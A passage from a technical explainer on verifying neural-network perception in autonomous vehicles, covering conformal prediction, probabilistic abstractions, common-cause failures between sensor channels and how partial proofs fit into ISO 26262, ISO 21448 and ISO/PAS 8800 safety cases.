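- For every function f, if ψ(f) holds then Φ(W(S(f))) holds, with a theorem prover.

Since the second statement covers every function, an engineer who retrains the network only has to prove ψ again.

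Joining the statements by hand is error-prone because the tools may represent the same quantity differently. In the crosswind example, the safety proof uses the measured position x, but the network receives (x + 4)/8. If an engineer forgot the conversion and gave the verifier the interval from −3.25 to 3.25 as the network's input, the verifier would analyse the network at positions from −30 to 22. Both proofs could succeed, even though the verifier had not proved the statement that the safety proof assumes. In Vehicle, the engineer writes ψ once, including the conversion, and the software translates it for the verifier and the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle to four theorem provers and completed the crosswind proof in each.

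Their larger example is a network that chooses drug doses. The property ψ is that the drug already in the patient's blood plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. A proof of about 1,200 lines then shows, by induction over the doses, that the concentration stays within the limit at all future times. Tools that track the reachable states step by step usually stop after at most a few hundred steps.

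The dosing network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, or about 9,100 parameters if the layers are fully connected. The most accurate distance network in the braking benchmark has 1.73 million. The dosing network's inputs are also plain numbers, such as the patient's age and weight, so ψ is easy to state. A perception network would need a formula describing its input images, and joining the tools doesn't provide one.

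The theorem prover doesn't check the verifier's result either. It accepts ψ as an axiom, so a bug in the verifier or in Vehicle could make the combined proof wrong. Daggitt and colleagues expect that verifiers that output checkable proofs could remove this dependence.

### When a value changes its meaning between modules

Even if each module satisfies its contract, the system can fail when two modules interpret the same value differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that an error in converting data between forms can produce correctly formatted data that invalidates all later reasoning. It recommends that an interface specify units, coordinates, time and uncertainty, as well as what a module should report when it can't determine an answer.

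In the braking contract, such differences can quickly add up. Suppose perception measures distance from the camera, which sits 1.8 metres behind the front bumper, while the controller is designed for distances from the bumper. Every estimate is then 1.8 metres too long for the controller. If each estimate is also 0.1 seconds old when it arrives, a car moving at 15 m/s has travelled another 1.5 metres. The total error is 3.3 metres, over the limit of 3.25, even though the network measured the distance perfectly. Testing the network against labelled images wouldn't reveal the problem if the labels also measure distance from the camera at the moment of exposure.

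Uncertainty is just as easy to misread. If perception reports "25 metres, plus or minus 2", the 2 metres may be a standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, a controller that treats it as a hard limit will be wrong on about a third of frames. On about 16% of all frames, perception will overestimate the distance by more than 2 metres, which is the more dangerous error.

An empty list of obstacles can also mean either that the road is clear or that fog has left the detector unable to detect any. If the interface has no separate value for "unknown", the controller treats both cases as a clear road, and they cannot be distinguished in any proof about the controller.

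## How do error rates of the unverified parts add up?

When nobody can prove an assumption, an engineer can measure how often it fails and include that rate in the guarantee. If a theorem needs several assumptions, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. For example, if the characterizer misses a bend in 0.1% of frames and the features leave the recorded box in 1.3%, at most 1.4% of frames fall outside the proof about the head. Even when the failure rate per frame is small, the probability of at least one failure during a drive can be large. Redundant channels can reduce the total, but multiplying their miss rates is correct only if they fail independently. A measured rate holds only under conditions like those in which it was measured, so a change of weather or controller can invalidate it.

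### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a detector finds the van in all of 3,000 independent trials. Its miss rate p may still be above zero, because a detector with miss rate p passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the detector never misses the van in 3,000 trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 0.1%, because a detector with a higher rate would miss the van at least once in 95% or more of such tests. A single miss would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a miss.

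The trials have to be independent, and frames from the same drive are not. If the 3,000 frames come from 100 drives, the engineer may have only 100 independent trials and a limit of 3%. The trials must also be new to the detector. If engineers fix every miss and repeat the same test, the detector will eventually pass it whatever its true miss rate.

### Conformal prediction step by step

The zero-failure bound applies to events that either happen or don't. A braking contract also needs a limit on the size of an error, such as how far perception overestimates the distance to the van. Conformal prediction computes such a limit from data:

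1. Choose a score, for instance the overestimate in metres.
2. Compute the score for N labelled examples that the engineer didn't use to train the network. These are the calibration data.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the limit, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the failure rate the engineer will accept.

If a new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so the score stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. The same counting argument gave the bound for the recorded box.

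With N = 199 and α = 5%, k is 190. If the 190th smallest overestimate is 2.1 metres, the overestimate on the next example is at most 2.1 metres with at least 95% probability. That is within the 2.5 metres the braking contract allows at 20 frames a second. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999, the limit is the largest recorded error. The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the scores.

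As with the recorded box, the 95% is an average over possible data sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage, meaning the share of new examples within the limit, typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points in either direction, and with 999, by about 0.7 points. The zero-failure bound separates these two kinds of uncertainty by giving both a miss rate and the confidence that the data support it.

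The 95% is also an average over driving conditions. Suppose 90% of driving happens by day and 10% at night. If the limit holds for 99% of daytime frames and 59% of night-time frames, the average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. The guarantee is correct, even though the limit fails in 41% of night-time frames.

Calibrating each condition separately solves this only for the conditions the engineer listed, and it takes a lot of data. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of road, and day or night make 24 combinations. A 99.9% guarantee in each one needs at least 999 examples per combination, or 23,976 in total. Individual scenes can't be calibrated separately, because each exact scene occurs only once.

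### From one frame to a whole drive

Suppose perception meets its contract with probability 99.9% on each frame. At 20 frames a second, 10 seconds of driving contain 200 frames. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the per-frame failure probabilities, 200 × 0.1% = 20%. The contract therefore holds for all 10 seconds with probability at least 80%.

The union bound gives a probability of at least 80% for a drive without failures, however the failures depend on each other. Assuming independence raises this only slightly, to 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 81.9%. If either all 200 frames failed or none did, the probability would be 99.9%. The per-frame rate alone doesn't determine where the true value lies between 80% and 99.9%.

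To justify a tighter figure, an engineer can score whole drives instead of frames. Each drive's score is its largest error, and conformal prediction then gives a limit that holds for an entire new drive with the chosen probability. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains why separate limits for each time step are not enough: prediction errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. The union bound is one remedy, but it needs a lot of data. For 95% confidence over 90 steps, each step may fail in only 0.056% of drives, which requires at least 1,799 recorded drives, compared with at least 19 when scoring whole drives.

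Clustering of failures lowers the risk only when a single bad frame counts as a failure. Suppose the tracking software can bridge two missed frames but loses the van after three in a row, and the detector misses 5% of frames. If misses were independent, the detector would miss any given three frames in a row with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If misses usually last for many frames, the probability could be close to 5%. Assuming independence when failures cluster could therefore understate the risk here by a factor of 400, whereas in the 200-frame example it can overstate the risk by a factor of up to about 180.

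### Separate limits for separate states

Perception errors often depend on the vehicle's state; for instance, images blur at high speed. A single error limit for all states has to be wide enough for the worst state, and the safety proof may then fail. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the possible states into M regions and compute a limit for each.

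A run's score in a region is its largest error there. If the limit for each of the M regions fails in at most α/M of runs, the union bound gives a total failure rate of at most α. The bound now sums over regions instead of time steps. With seven regions and α = 5%, each limit has to hold in 99.3% of runs, compared with 99.94% if there were a limit for each of 90 time steps.

Waite and colleagues then compute all the states the vehicle could reach if every perception error took its worst value within these limits. The real run stays inside this set with at least 95% probability.

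They tested the method on the mountain car, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it first has to gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. They used 500 of the 2,000 calibration runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to compute the limits. Using the same runs for both could make the limits too small.

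| Error limits | Widest range of possible positions (track length 1.8) | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Limits that vary by time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Limits for seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The regions halve the uncertainty in the car's position compared with limits that vary with time, but the computation takes five times as long. When the set of possible positions overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow both cases.

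The follow-up article, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, lets the engineer allow more failures in some regions than in others, as long as the total stays at 5%. With seven regions, unequal allocation made almost no difference. On 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time with equal allocation and 94.8% with unequal allocation, close to the guaranteed 95%. The article also reports smaller reachable sets than the time-based method on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

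### A table of errors in place of the network

An error limit treats every error within it as possible and does not account for large errors being rare. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) use error frequencies instead in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. For each true state, they count how often the network outputs each possible estimate on labelled images. These frequencies then replace the camera and the network. They call this a probabilistic abstraction of perception.

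The controller turns each estimate into a command, and the motion model turns the command into a new state. The whole system becomes a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A model checker can then compute the probability that the vehicle ever reaches a failure state. Unlike a contract that must always hold, this analysis is useful even for a network that sometimes makes dangerous errors.

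Watson and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing network TaxiNet. They built separate tables for bright and dark images, because the network put the heading in the right range for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Failure again means straying more than 8 metres or 35 degrees from the centreline. The results below cover two periods of 20 time steps each. They are worst cases over all starting distributions that give the aircraft at least a 90% probability of being near the centreline and pointing roughly along it.

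| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Single table from all images | 30.7% |

Using the single table amounts to redrawing the lighting at random at every time step. The resulting 30.7% is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

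For longer journeys, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that doesn't require separate periods to be independent. Let φ be a condition on the probabilities of the starting states. Suppose that whenever φ holds at the start of a period, the probability of failure during it is at most ε, and φ holds again at the end for the runs that haven't failed. Then k periods in a row fail with probability at most

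1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In an example from the paper, a system is in one of two states and fails within a period with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. The condition φ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start that φ allows has probability 0.7 of being in state 1, so the worst-case failure probability ε is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17 (the paper gives 0.15, which is too low for this start). The runs that survive are in state 1 with probability 0.58, so φ still holds and the same ε applies to the next period. Without φ, the surviving runs could be more likely to be in state 1 than at the start, which could make the second period riskier than the first.

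For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 1% per period of 20 steps, so the failure probability after 50 periods is at most 39%. If bright and dark periods can follow each other in any order, ε rises to 30.6%, and the bound exceeds 97% after ten periods, which is correct but too loose to be of much use.

The team's other case study is F1Tenth, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that estimates its position from 21 lidar readings. From a good start, it failed on four left turns with a probability of up to 33.8%, on four right turns with 6.9%, and never on four straights. They suggest a designer might accept this car on a clockwise track but not on an anticlockwise one. The rule for arbitrary sequences is much looser, partly because it allows worse starts, and gives 43% for any four segments that are either straight or turn right.

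These figures depend on the assumption that the network's estimate at each step is an independent draw from the table. A wet patch on the taxiway that causes a wrong estimate in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so the aircraft may receive the same wrong command many times in a row. As with the tracker that can't bridge three misses, this can make the true risk much higher than the calculated one. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt", because they analysed simplified models.

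### When the controller changes what the camera sees

A new controller can make a calibrated limit fail, even if the light, camera and network stay the same, by taking the camera more often to places where perception is worse. Suppose perception sets, each a list of possible positions, contain the true position in 98% of images near the centreline of a taxiway and 83% near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, average coverage is 95%. If a new controller kept the camera near the edge half the time, coverage would fall to 90.5%.

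This problem limits the guarantee that Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) can give in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their shield blocks dangerous commands before the aircraft carries them out. They first build it as if perception were perfect. In each state, it allows a command only if some later sequence of commands keeps the probability of failure over the next few steps at or below a threshold λ. They then use conformal prediction to make the network report a set of possible states instead of one, and the shield allows a command only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

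The team used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft and divided its position and heading into 15 states. They collected 5,500 images with the robot at random places on the taxiway and set aside 15% of them for calibration. They set the target coverage at 95%, 99% or 99.5%, and computed the probability of failure over runs of up to 30 steps.

The shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that used a single estimate. But higher coverage produces larger sets of possible states, and the robot gets stuck when no command is safe in every state in the set. At 99% and 99.5% coverage, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield. At 95%, it could both fail less often and complete more runs. Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the fallback. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait, but a car in fast traffic sometimes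 can't.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety bound only for perfect perception. If the robot starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the limit on the probability of failure at each step. Even with λ = 0.1, the strictest threshold they tested, the bound reaches 96% over 30 steps. This is a worst case, but it shows that a limit on each step can give only a weak guarantee over many steps.

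The paper leaves the guarantee for imperfect perception unproved because the shield changes where the robot goes, so the images the robot sees no longer follow the distribution of the calibration images. It proposes driving with the shield, recalibrating on the new images, rebuilding the shield and repeating. But each new shield changes the images again, and the paper leaves open whether this process would establish the guarantee.

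Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the calibration runs with the same controller that they verify, so retuning the controller requires new runs. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans a robot's movements from camera images, adds a calibrated check that the features stay in the region where most of the calibration features lay. This check can detect when a controller leads to features outside that region, but the conformal guarantee still assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. A controller could keep the features inside the region and still spend more time than the calibration runs did in the parts where errors are large.

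### Does the guarantee survive in a new environment?

A safety guarantee calibrated on one distribution may no longer hold after the environment changes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses this with a robust form of conformal prediction. The simplest version is to calibrate for more coverage than required. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points between the old and new environments, a limit calibrated to hold 98% of the time will still hold at least 95% of the time. The engineer then has to justify the 3-point figure, which is again an assumption about the new environment.

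The mountain-car studies recalibrate instead. The network learned from images with different levels of contrast, and the researchers then blurred the images in all calibration and test runs. The limits hold for blurred images because the calibration data contain the blur, but they would not cover a kind of blur that appeared only after calibration. Watson and colleagues prepare a separate table for each condition. This covers switches between bright and dark but not continuous shifts, such as the gradual change at dusk, which they leave to future work.

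*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the assumptions of an existing proof hold in the new environment. It also starts from a table of errors, but gives each entry a range instead of a single value. For example, if a network is wrong on 5 of 100 images in some state, the exact 95% confidence interval for its error rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that any error rates within these ranges could produce.

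The engineer collects labelled data in the new environment and calculates the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. If the network is wrong on 6 of 100 new images, that probability is roughly 94%, assuming all error rates were equally plausible beforehand. If it is wrong on 20, the probability is below 1%, and the old proof no longer offers much support.

The result is a nested guarantee, such as "with 90% confidence, the system succeeds with a probability of at least 95%". The 95% comes from the proof and the 90% from the check in the new environment. Keeping them separate is useful because more data from the new environment can raise the confidence if the model fits, but raising the guaranteed success probability requires a better system or a more precise model.

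Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The proof guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, although the agent succeeded in every test run. In four tests without a shift, the validity score was between 65% and 78%. In ten tests where they added a constant error to the estimates, the agent succeeded in between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs, and the validity score was zero each time.

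The method recognised large shifts reliably, but the team left out smaller ones because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the score behaves when conditions get only slightly worse. On the mountain car, they proved a success probability of 99.9% from two starting states, but in both the car was already on the final slope and moving at or near top speed.

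The overall score is also weaker than the theorem requires. Peper and colleagues calculate a score for each state and report the median, because states with little data would otherwise lower the result. The median can be high even if nearly half the states have error rates far outside their ranges, and those could be the states next to a barrier. The theorem needs the ranges to hold in all states at once. With 576 states, as in the target example, and a score of 99% in each, the probability that all the ranges hold would be only 0.3% if the states were independent. Concentrating on the states the vehicle is likely to visit, which the team suggests as future work, could reduce this problem.

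### Two channels that fail together

Suppose a camera network and a lidar detector each miss one object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the object. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss an object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Suppose that two channels each miss 0.001 of all objects, and that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as heavy spray that blinds both sensors. The common cause alone makes both channels miss 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of all objects, or 5 in 100,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance in only about one object per million. The total is around 50 times the rate for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, so adding a third channel that the same spray blinds would barely help.

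The channels don't need a shared component for this to happen. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time and each channel misses 5% of objects in fog and 0.05% in clear air. Each then misses about one in 1,000 overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is about 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, or 25 times the one in a million you get by multiplying the averages. An engineer can avoid this mistake by multiplying the rates within each condition before averaging.

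Testing can't easily establish that two channels are independent. In 3,000 trials, the expected number of joint misses is 0.003 if the channels are independent and 0.15 with the 5% common cause. In both cases, the trials will most likely produce no joint misses. The zero-failure bound then limits the joint miss rate to 0.1%, which is no better than the rate of a single channel. Distinguishing the two cases takes far more data or tests in the conditions most likely to affect both channels, such as spray, fog and low sun.

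## What can partial proofs contribute to an automotive safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A partial proof can support single claims within that argument. For a braking function, a proof about the head rules out one cause of a late stop, which is the head misreading good features. It doesn't cover the case where the backbone misses the van. A lidar guard can cover that case, but it reduces the requirements on the network under the standards only if the guard and the network are sufficiently independent, which is hard to claim when they share a sensor or a backbone. After an update that leaves the head unchanged, the theorem about the head remains true, but the team has to repeat the measurements that connect it to real driving.

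### Faults, insufficiencies and AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the three most relevant documents. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic equipment. Engineers give each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development process must be. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A to D, the strictest.

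A detector can run exactly as its engineers designed it and still miss a van in low sun. ISO 26262 is a poor fit for this case because nothing has broken, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of a system from its scope. The case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the performance of a component. Missing the van is an insufficiency of performance, while the specification is insufficient if nobody decided what the car should do about an overturned trailer.

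ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. Because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly, it gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project rather than detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. The weight of a proof about a head therefore depends on the argument the team builds around it.

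Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume a complete specification of requirements, but engineers train perception networks on large datasets without one. A characterizer supplies a small part of the missing specification by turning "a van is close" into a condition that a solver can use.

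ISO plans to revise all three documents. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. According to ISO, the comment period on a working draft of the next Part 9 closed on 3 March 2026. UL advised readers in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) not to expect the new edition before 2027. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, fourteen months after publishing it.

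### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers reduce the ASIL of a requirement by giving redundant versions of it to separate elements. For example, a team might split one requirement at level D into two at level B, one for the camera network and one for a lidar guard. The elements must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original level if they aren't.

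The standard distinguishes cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail, from common cause failures, in which a single event or root cause makes several elements fail directly. Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between elements can violate a safety requirement. Independence also rules out common cause failures.

ASIL decomposition requires redundant elements, each able to meet the safety goal without the other. A backbone and a head are not redundant, since the head can't detect a van without the backbone's features. So a proof about the head, however strong, doesn't lower the ASIL that the backbone has to meet.

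Decomposition also doesn't apply to requirements about random hardware failures. It adjusts how rigorously engineers must develop each channel, but it doesn't justify multiplying the channels' miss rates.

### A short argument for a braking function

Suppose a car has a camera network with a verified head, a monitor on the features and a lidar guard. The safety case's top-level claim is that on a dry road in clear air, at up to 15 m/s, the car stops before it hits a stationary van in its lane.

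As in the braking contract, the car needs 21.75 metres to stop, and the controller brakes when the estimated distance is 25 metres or less. The characterizer c reports whether a stationary van is within 22.5 metres. The solver has proved that

h(z) ≤ 25 for every z in S with c(z) = 1.

At 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.75 metres between frames, so it records at least one frame while the van is between 22.5 and 21.75 metres away. If the characterizer would recognise the van in that frame and its features lie in S, the controller brakes in time.

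Waiting for the lidar's next turn and processing its points can add about 0.15 seconds, or 2.2 metres of travel, so the guard must be certain to detect the van from about 24 metres away.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption left open | Who must support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For features in S that the characterizer marks as a close van, the head's estimate is at most 25 m | Solver's proof | The solver is sound, rounding makes no difference, and the car runs the verified weights | Verification engineers |
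| The characterizer recognises every close van | Miss rate on new labelled drives | Future drives resemble the test drives | Perception team |
| The features lie in S | Monitor's check on every frame | The car can respond to an alarm safely and in time | System engineers |
| The guard brakes if the network misses the van | Proof for ground removal, tests for the later steps | The beams return, and no later step discards the van | Guard team and lidar supplier |
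| The network and the guard don't miss the same van | Dependent failure analysis, tests in difficult conditions | The team has found every important common cause | Safety engineers and an independent assessor |
| The car stops within 21.75 m of the braking command | Calculation and track tests | Deceleration is at least 6 m/s² and the delay at most 0.2 s | Brake engineers |
| The function operates only in clear air, on dry roads and at up to 15 m/s | Speed limiter, tests of weather detection | The car recognises haze and wet roads early enough | Vehicle manufacturer |

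Only the claim about the head rests mainly on a proof, though the claim about the guard rests partly on one. The last claim is easy to overlook because the theorems assume it. Bansal and colleagues list as an assumption that the safety software operates within its stated limits, and someone still has to show that it does.

A safety case also needs to support the steps between its claims. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes example "assurance claim points", where a team justifies its confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The step from the monitor's check to the theorem about the head fails if the monitor accepts a wider box than the solver verified, so that step needs an assurance claim point.

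Verifiers have bugs, so they are themselves a source of risk. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the tools that support the AI safety life cycle. A team could address this risk for the head by running a second verifier, which takes little compute for a network that small.

### Which hazards does the proof about the head affect?

One way to judge the theorem's value is to ask which accidents the safety argument could not rule out without it. For example, the backbone could produce good features for a van 22 metres away and the head could still estimate its distance as 28 metres. The theorem excludes this error for every z in S that the characterizer marks as a close van.

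If the backbone gives the van the features of an empty road, the characterizer reports no van and the theorem doesn't apply. The guard has to catch this error. On a wet road, the car may need more than 25 metres to stop, so it can still hit the van even if every statement about the head is true.

The theorem also doesn't rule out needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. A head that output zero metres for every image would satisfy h(z) ≤ 25, and the car would brake all the time. The safety case needs a separate claim about false alarms, with its own evidence.

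A theorem can be correct but address a different hazard from the one in the safety claim. Cheng and colleagues proved that Audi's network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. That supports a claim about leaving the lane, but not one about stopping for a van.

Recorded failures give a rough measure of how useful the proof is. Suppose the team collects 200 frames in which an earlier version of the network gave a dangerously long estimate, and runs the characterizer on each one. If the characterizer recognises the van in 20 of them, the features were good enough in those 20 and the head probably caused the error. Proving the property for a corrected head would prevent failures like those 20, provided their features lie in S. Preventing failures like the other 180 would require a better backbone or a guard.

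The guard further narrows the theorem's contribution, because it brakes for the van whatever the head computes. The theorem adds protection only where the guard's assumptions fail but those about the camera still hold. For example, a van with an extremely absorbent surface might return no lidar beams but be plainly visible to a camera. Dense fog would probably violate both sets of assumptions, so the theorem would add no protection there.

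### Are the guard and the network independent enough?

If the network uses both camera and lidar, as TransFuser++ does, dirt on the lidar affects both channels, which is a common cause failure under the standard. The team could argue that the network still works from the camera alone, but would have to test it without lidar data to show that.

A camera-only network avoids this problem. Both channels may still depend on the same power supply, computer, clock and calibration file. They also use the same brakes, so decomposition can lower the level of the detection requirements but not the level of the brakes.

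Shared training data can make two networks fail together even if they share no hardware. If no recorded drive contains an overturned trailer, both networks may miss one. A classical guard is less exposed to this problem because it isn't trained, though engineers may have tuned its filters on the same recordings. Lidar failures can also carry over to the camera network if engineers label camera images automatically from lidar points. A dark van that returns no points gets no label, so the camera network learns to ignore the kind of van that the guard can't detect.

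Two network heads that share a backbone are the clearest example of channels that aren't independent, so the team can't use one head as the redundant channel for the other. The requirements on both heads keep the original Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and so does the backbone, which nobody can verify.

Bansal and colleagues use the word "independent" more loosely than ISO 26262 does. Their condition, that no chain of arrows connects the two functions, excludes only cascading failures, so it corresponds to freedom from interference. Independence under ISO 26262 would also require the team to rule out common-cause failures in the shared sensor or backbone. An assessor therefore can't assume that functions described as independent in the paper are independent enough for ASIL decomposition.

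Comparing two channels doesn't help when both are wrong in the same way. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors fail but their readings are less than 5 °C apart, the system detects no fault. Similarly, in a car, a wrong mounting position in a shared calibration file could make the camera's and the lidar's distances both 3 metres too long. The comparison would find no error, although the braking contract allows only 2.5 metres.

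Even a human driver can miss the same object as a camera. Aslam and colleagues recall a 2016 accident in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a brightly lit sky, and the driver didn't recognise it either.

Most of these examples involve no broken part, so a dependent failure analysis that lists only malfunctions would miss them. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis to the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. The extension matters for a camera and a lidar even if they share no electronics, because the same spray can blind both.

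### Two stacks in one car

NVIDIA and Mobileye describe production designs that run a conventional safety stack beside an end-to-end network. This is the layout of a guard, but the layout alone does not establish any safety property. An assessor should look for an equivalent of Perception Simplex's detectability condition and speed limit, and for an analysis of what the two stacks share. Without a stated condition and a proof, the evidence for the conventional stack comes from testing, as it does for the network, although the conventional stack may be very good software and its rules may be easier to inspect than a network's weights.

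Some research designs also rely on tests alone. Aslam and colleagues built a monitor that compares the object list from a camera network with the list from a lidar network. It considers only objects inside a region around the car, calculated from speed, steering angle and similar data. At least two kinds of sensor data must consistently show each object in that region. The team set the thresholds for agreement by experiment and evaluated the monitor qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory. The comparison cannot reveal that both networks have missed a pedestrian, because the pedestrian is absent from both lists.

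### What an update leaves standing

If the team trains a new backbone and keeps the head, the theorem about the head is still true, because it depends only on h, S and c. But S, the characterizer's training data and the monitor's limits all came from the old backbone's features.

The characterizer is the most likely to go wrong unnoticed. In the two-feature example, it reports a right bend when z₂ ≥ 0.6. Suppose right bends used to give values of z₂ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the new backbone gives values between 0.5 and 0.8. The new values all lie inside the box from 0 to 1, so the monitor raises no alarm. If they are evenly spread, the characterizer now misses a third of the right bends, and the theorem no longer covers those bends.

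Training the new backbone with the head frozen doesn't prevent this. The training penalises wrong outputs, which keeps the features useful to the head. But the characterizer isn't part of this training, so its threshold may no longer be correct for the new features.

The team can reuse its image labels, because the images haven't changed. It runs them through the new backbone, records a new feature set S′ and trains a new characterizer c′. It may not have to repeat the proof about the head. The solver can search for a z with

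z ∈ S′, c′(z) = 1, and either z ∉ S or c(z) = 0.

If the old theorem covers every feature value that the new argument needs, the team does not have to prove the property again. Otherwise, the team has to prove it for at least the values that the old theorem left out.

Besides the layer-by-layer checks, Cheng and Yan offer other ways to avoid a full proof when S grows. One uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. Suppose the head's output changes by at most 5 metres per unit change in the features, and the old proof showed that the estimate is at most 24 metres. If every new feature value lies within 0.1 of an old one, the estimate is at most 24 + 5 × 0.1 = 24.5 metres, still below 25. At a distance of 0.3 the bound would be 25.5 metres, and the team would need the solver again. If the proof uses a characterizer, the nearby old value must also be one that the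 characterizer marked as a close van, because the old proof set no limit on the others.

Cheng and Yan also reuse network abstractions, which are simpler networks whose output is always at least as large as the original's. An upper limit proved for the abstraction therefore holds for the original too. If the abstraction still bounds the head after fine-tuning, the old proof still applies. They intend this for small changes, such as fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.001. A head trained from scratch would probably need a new proof.

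| Change | Existing proofs | What the team must check again |
|---|---|---|
| New backbone, same head | Head theorem still true | Feature set, characterizer, monitor limits, error rates, joint misses with the guard |
| Fine-tuned head | Head theorem needs a reuse check or a new proof | Error rates of the network's estimates |
| Wider feature set after justified alarms | Head theorem covers only the old values | The added values |
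| Lidar mounted at a different height | Guard's condition needs new constants | Speed limit, calibration, tests of the guard |
| New kind of road or weather | Both theorems still true | Whether their assumptions hold there, and every measured rate |

The guard's geometric proof remains valid after any change to the network, which is a practical advantage for a manufacturer that retrains often. However, the claim that the network and the guard don't miss the same van must be established again, because a new backbone may fail on different vans. ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and on retraining, re-validation and re-approval, so the team has to review its argument as well as its test results after retraining.
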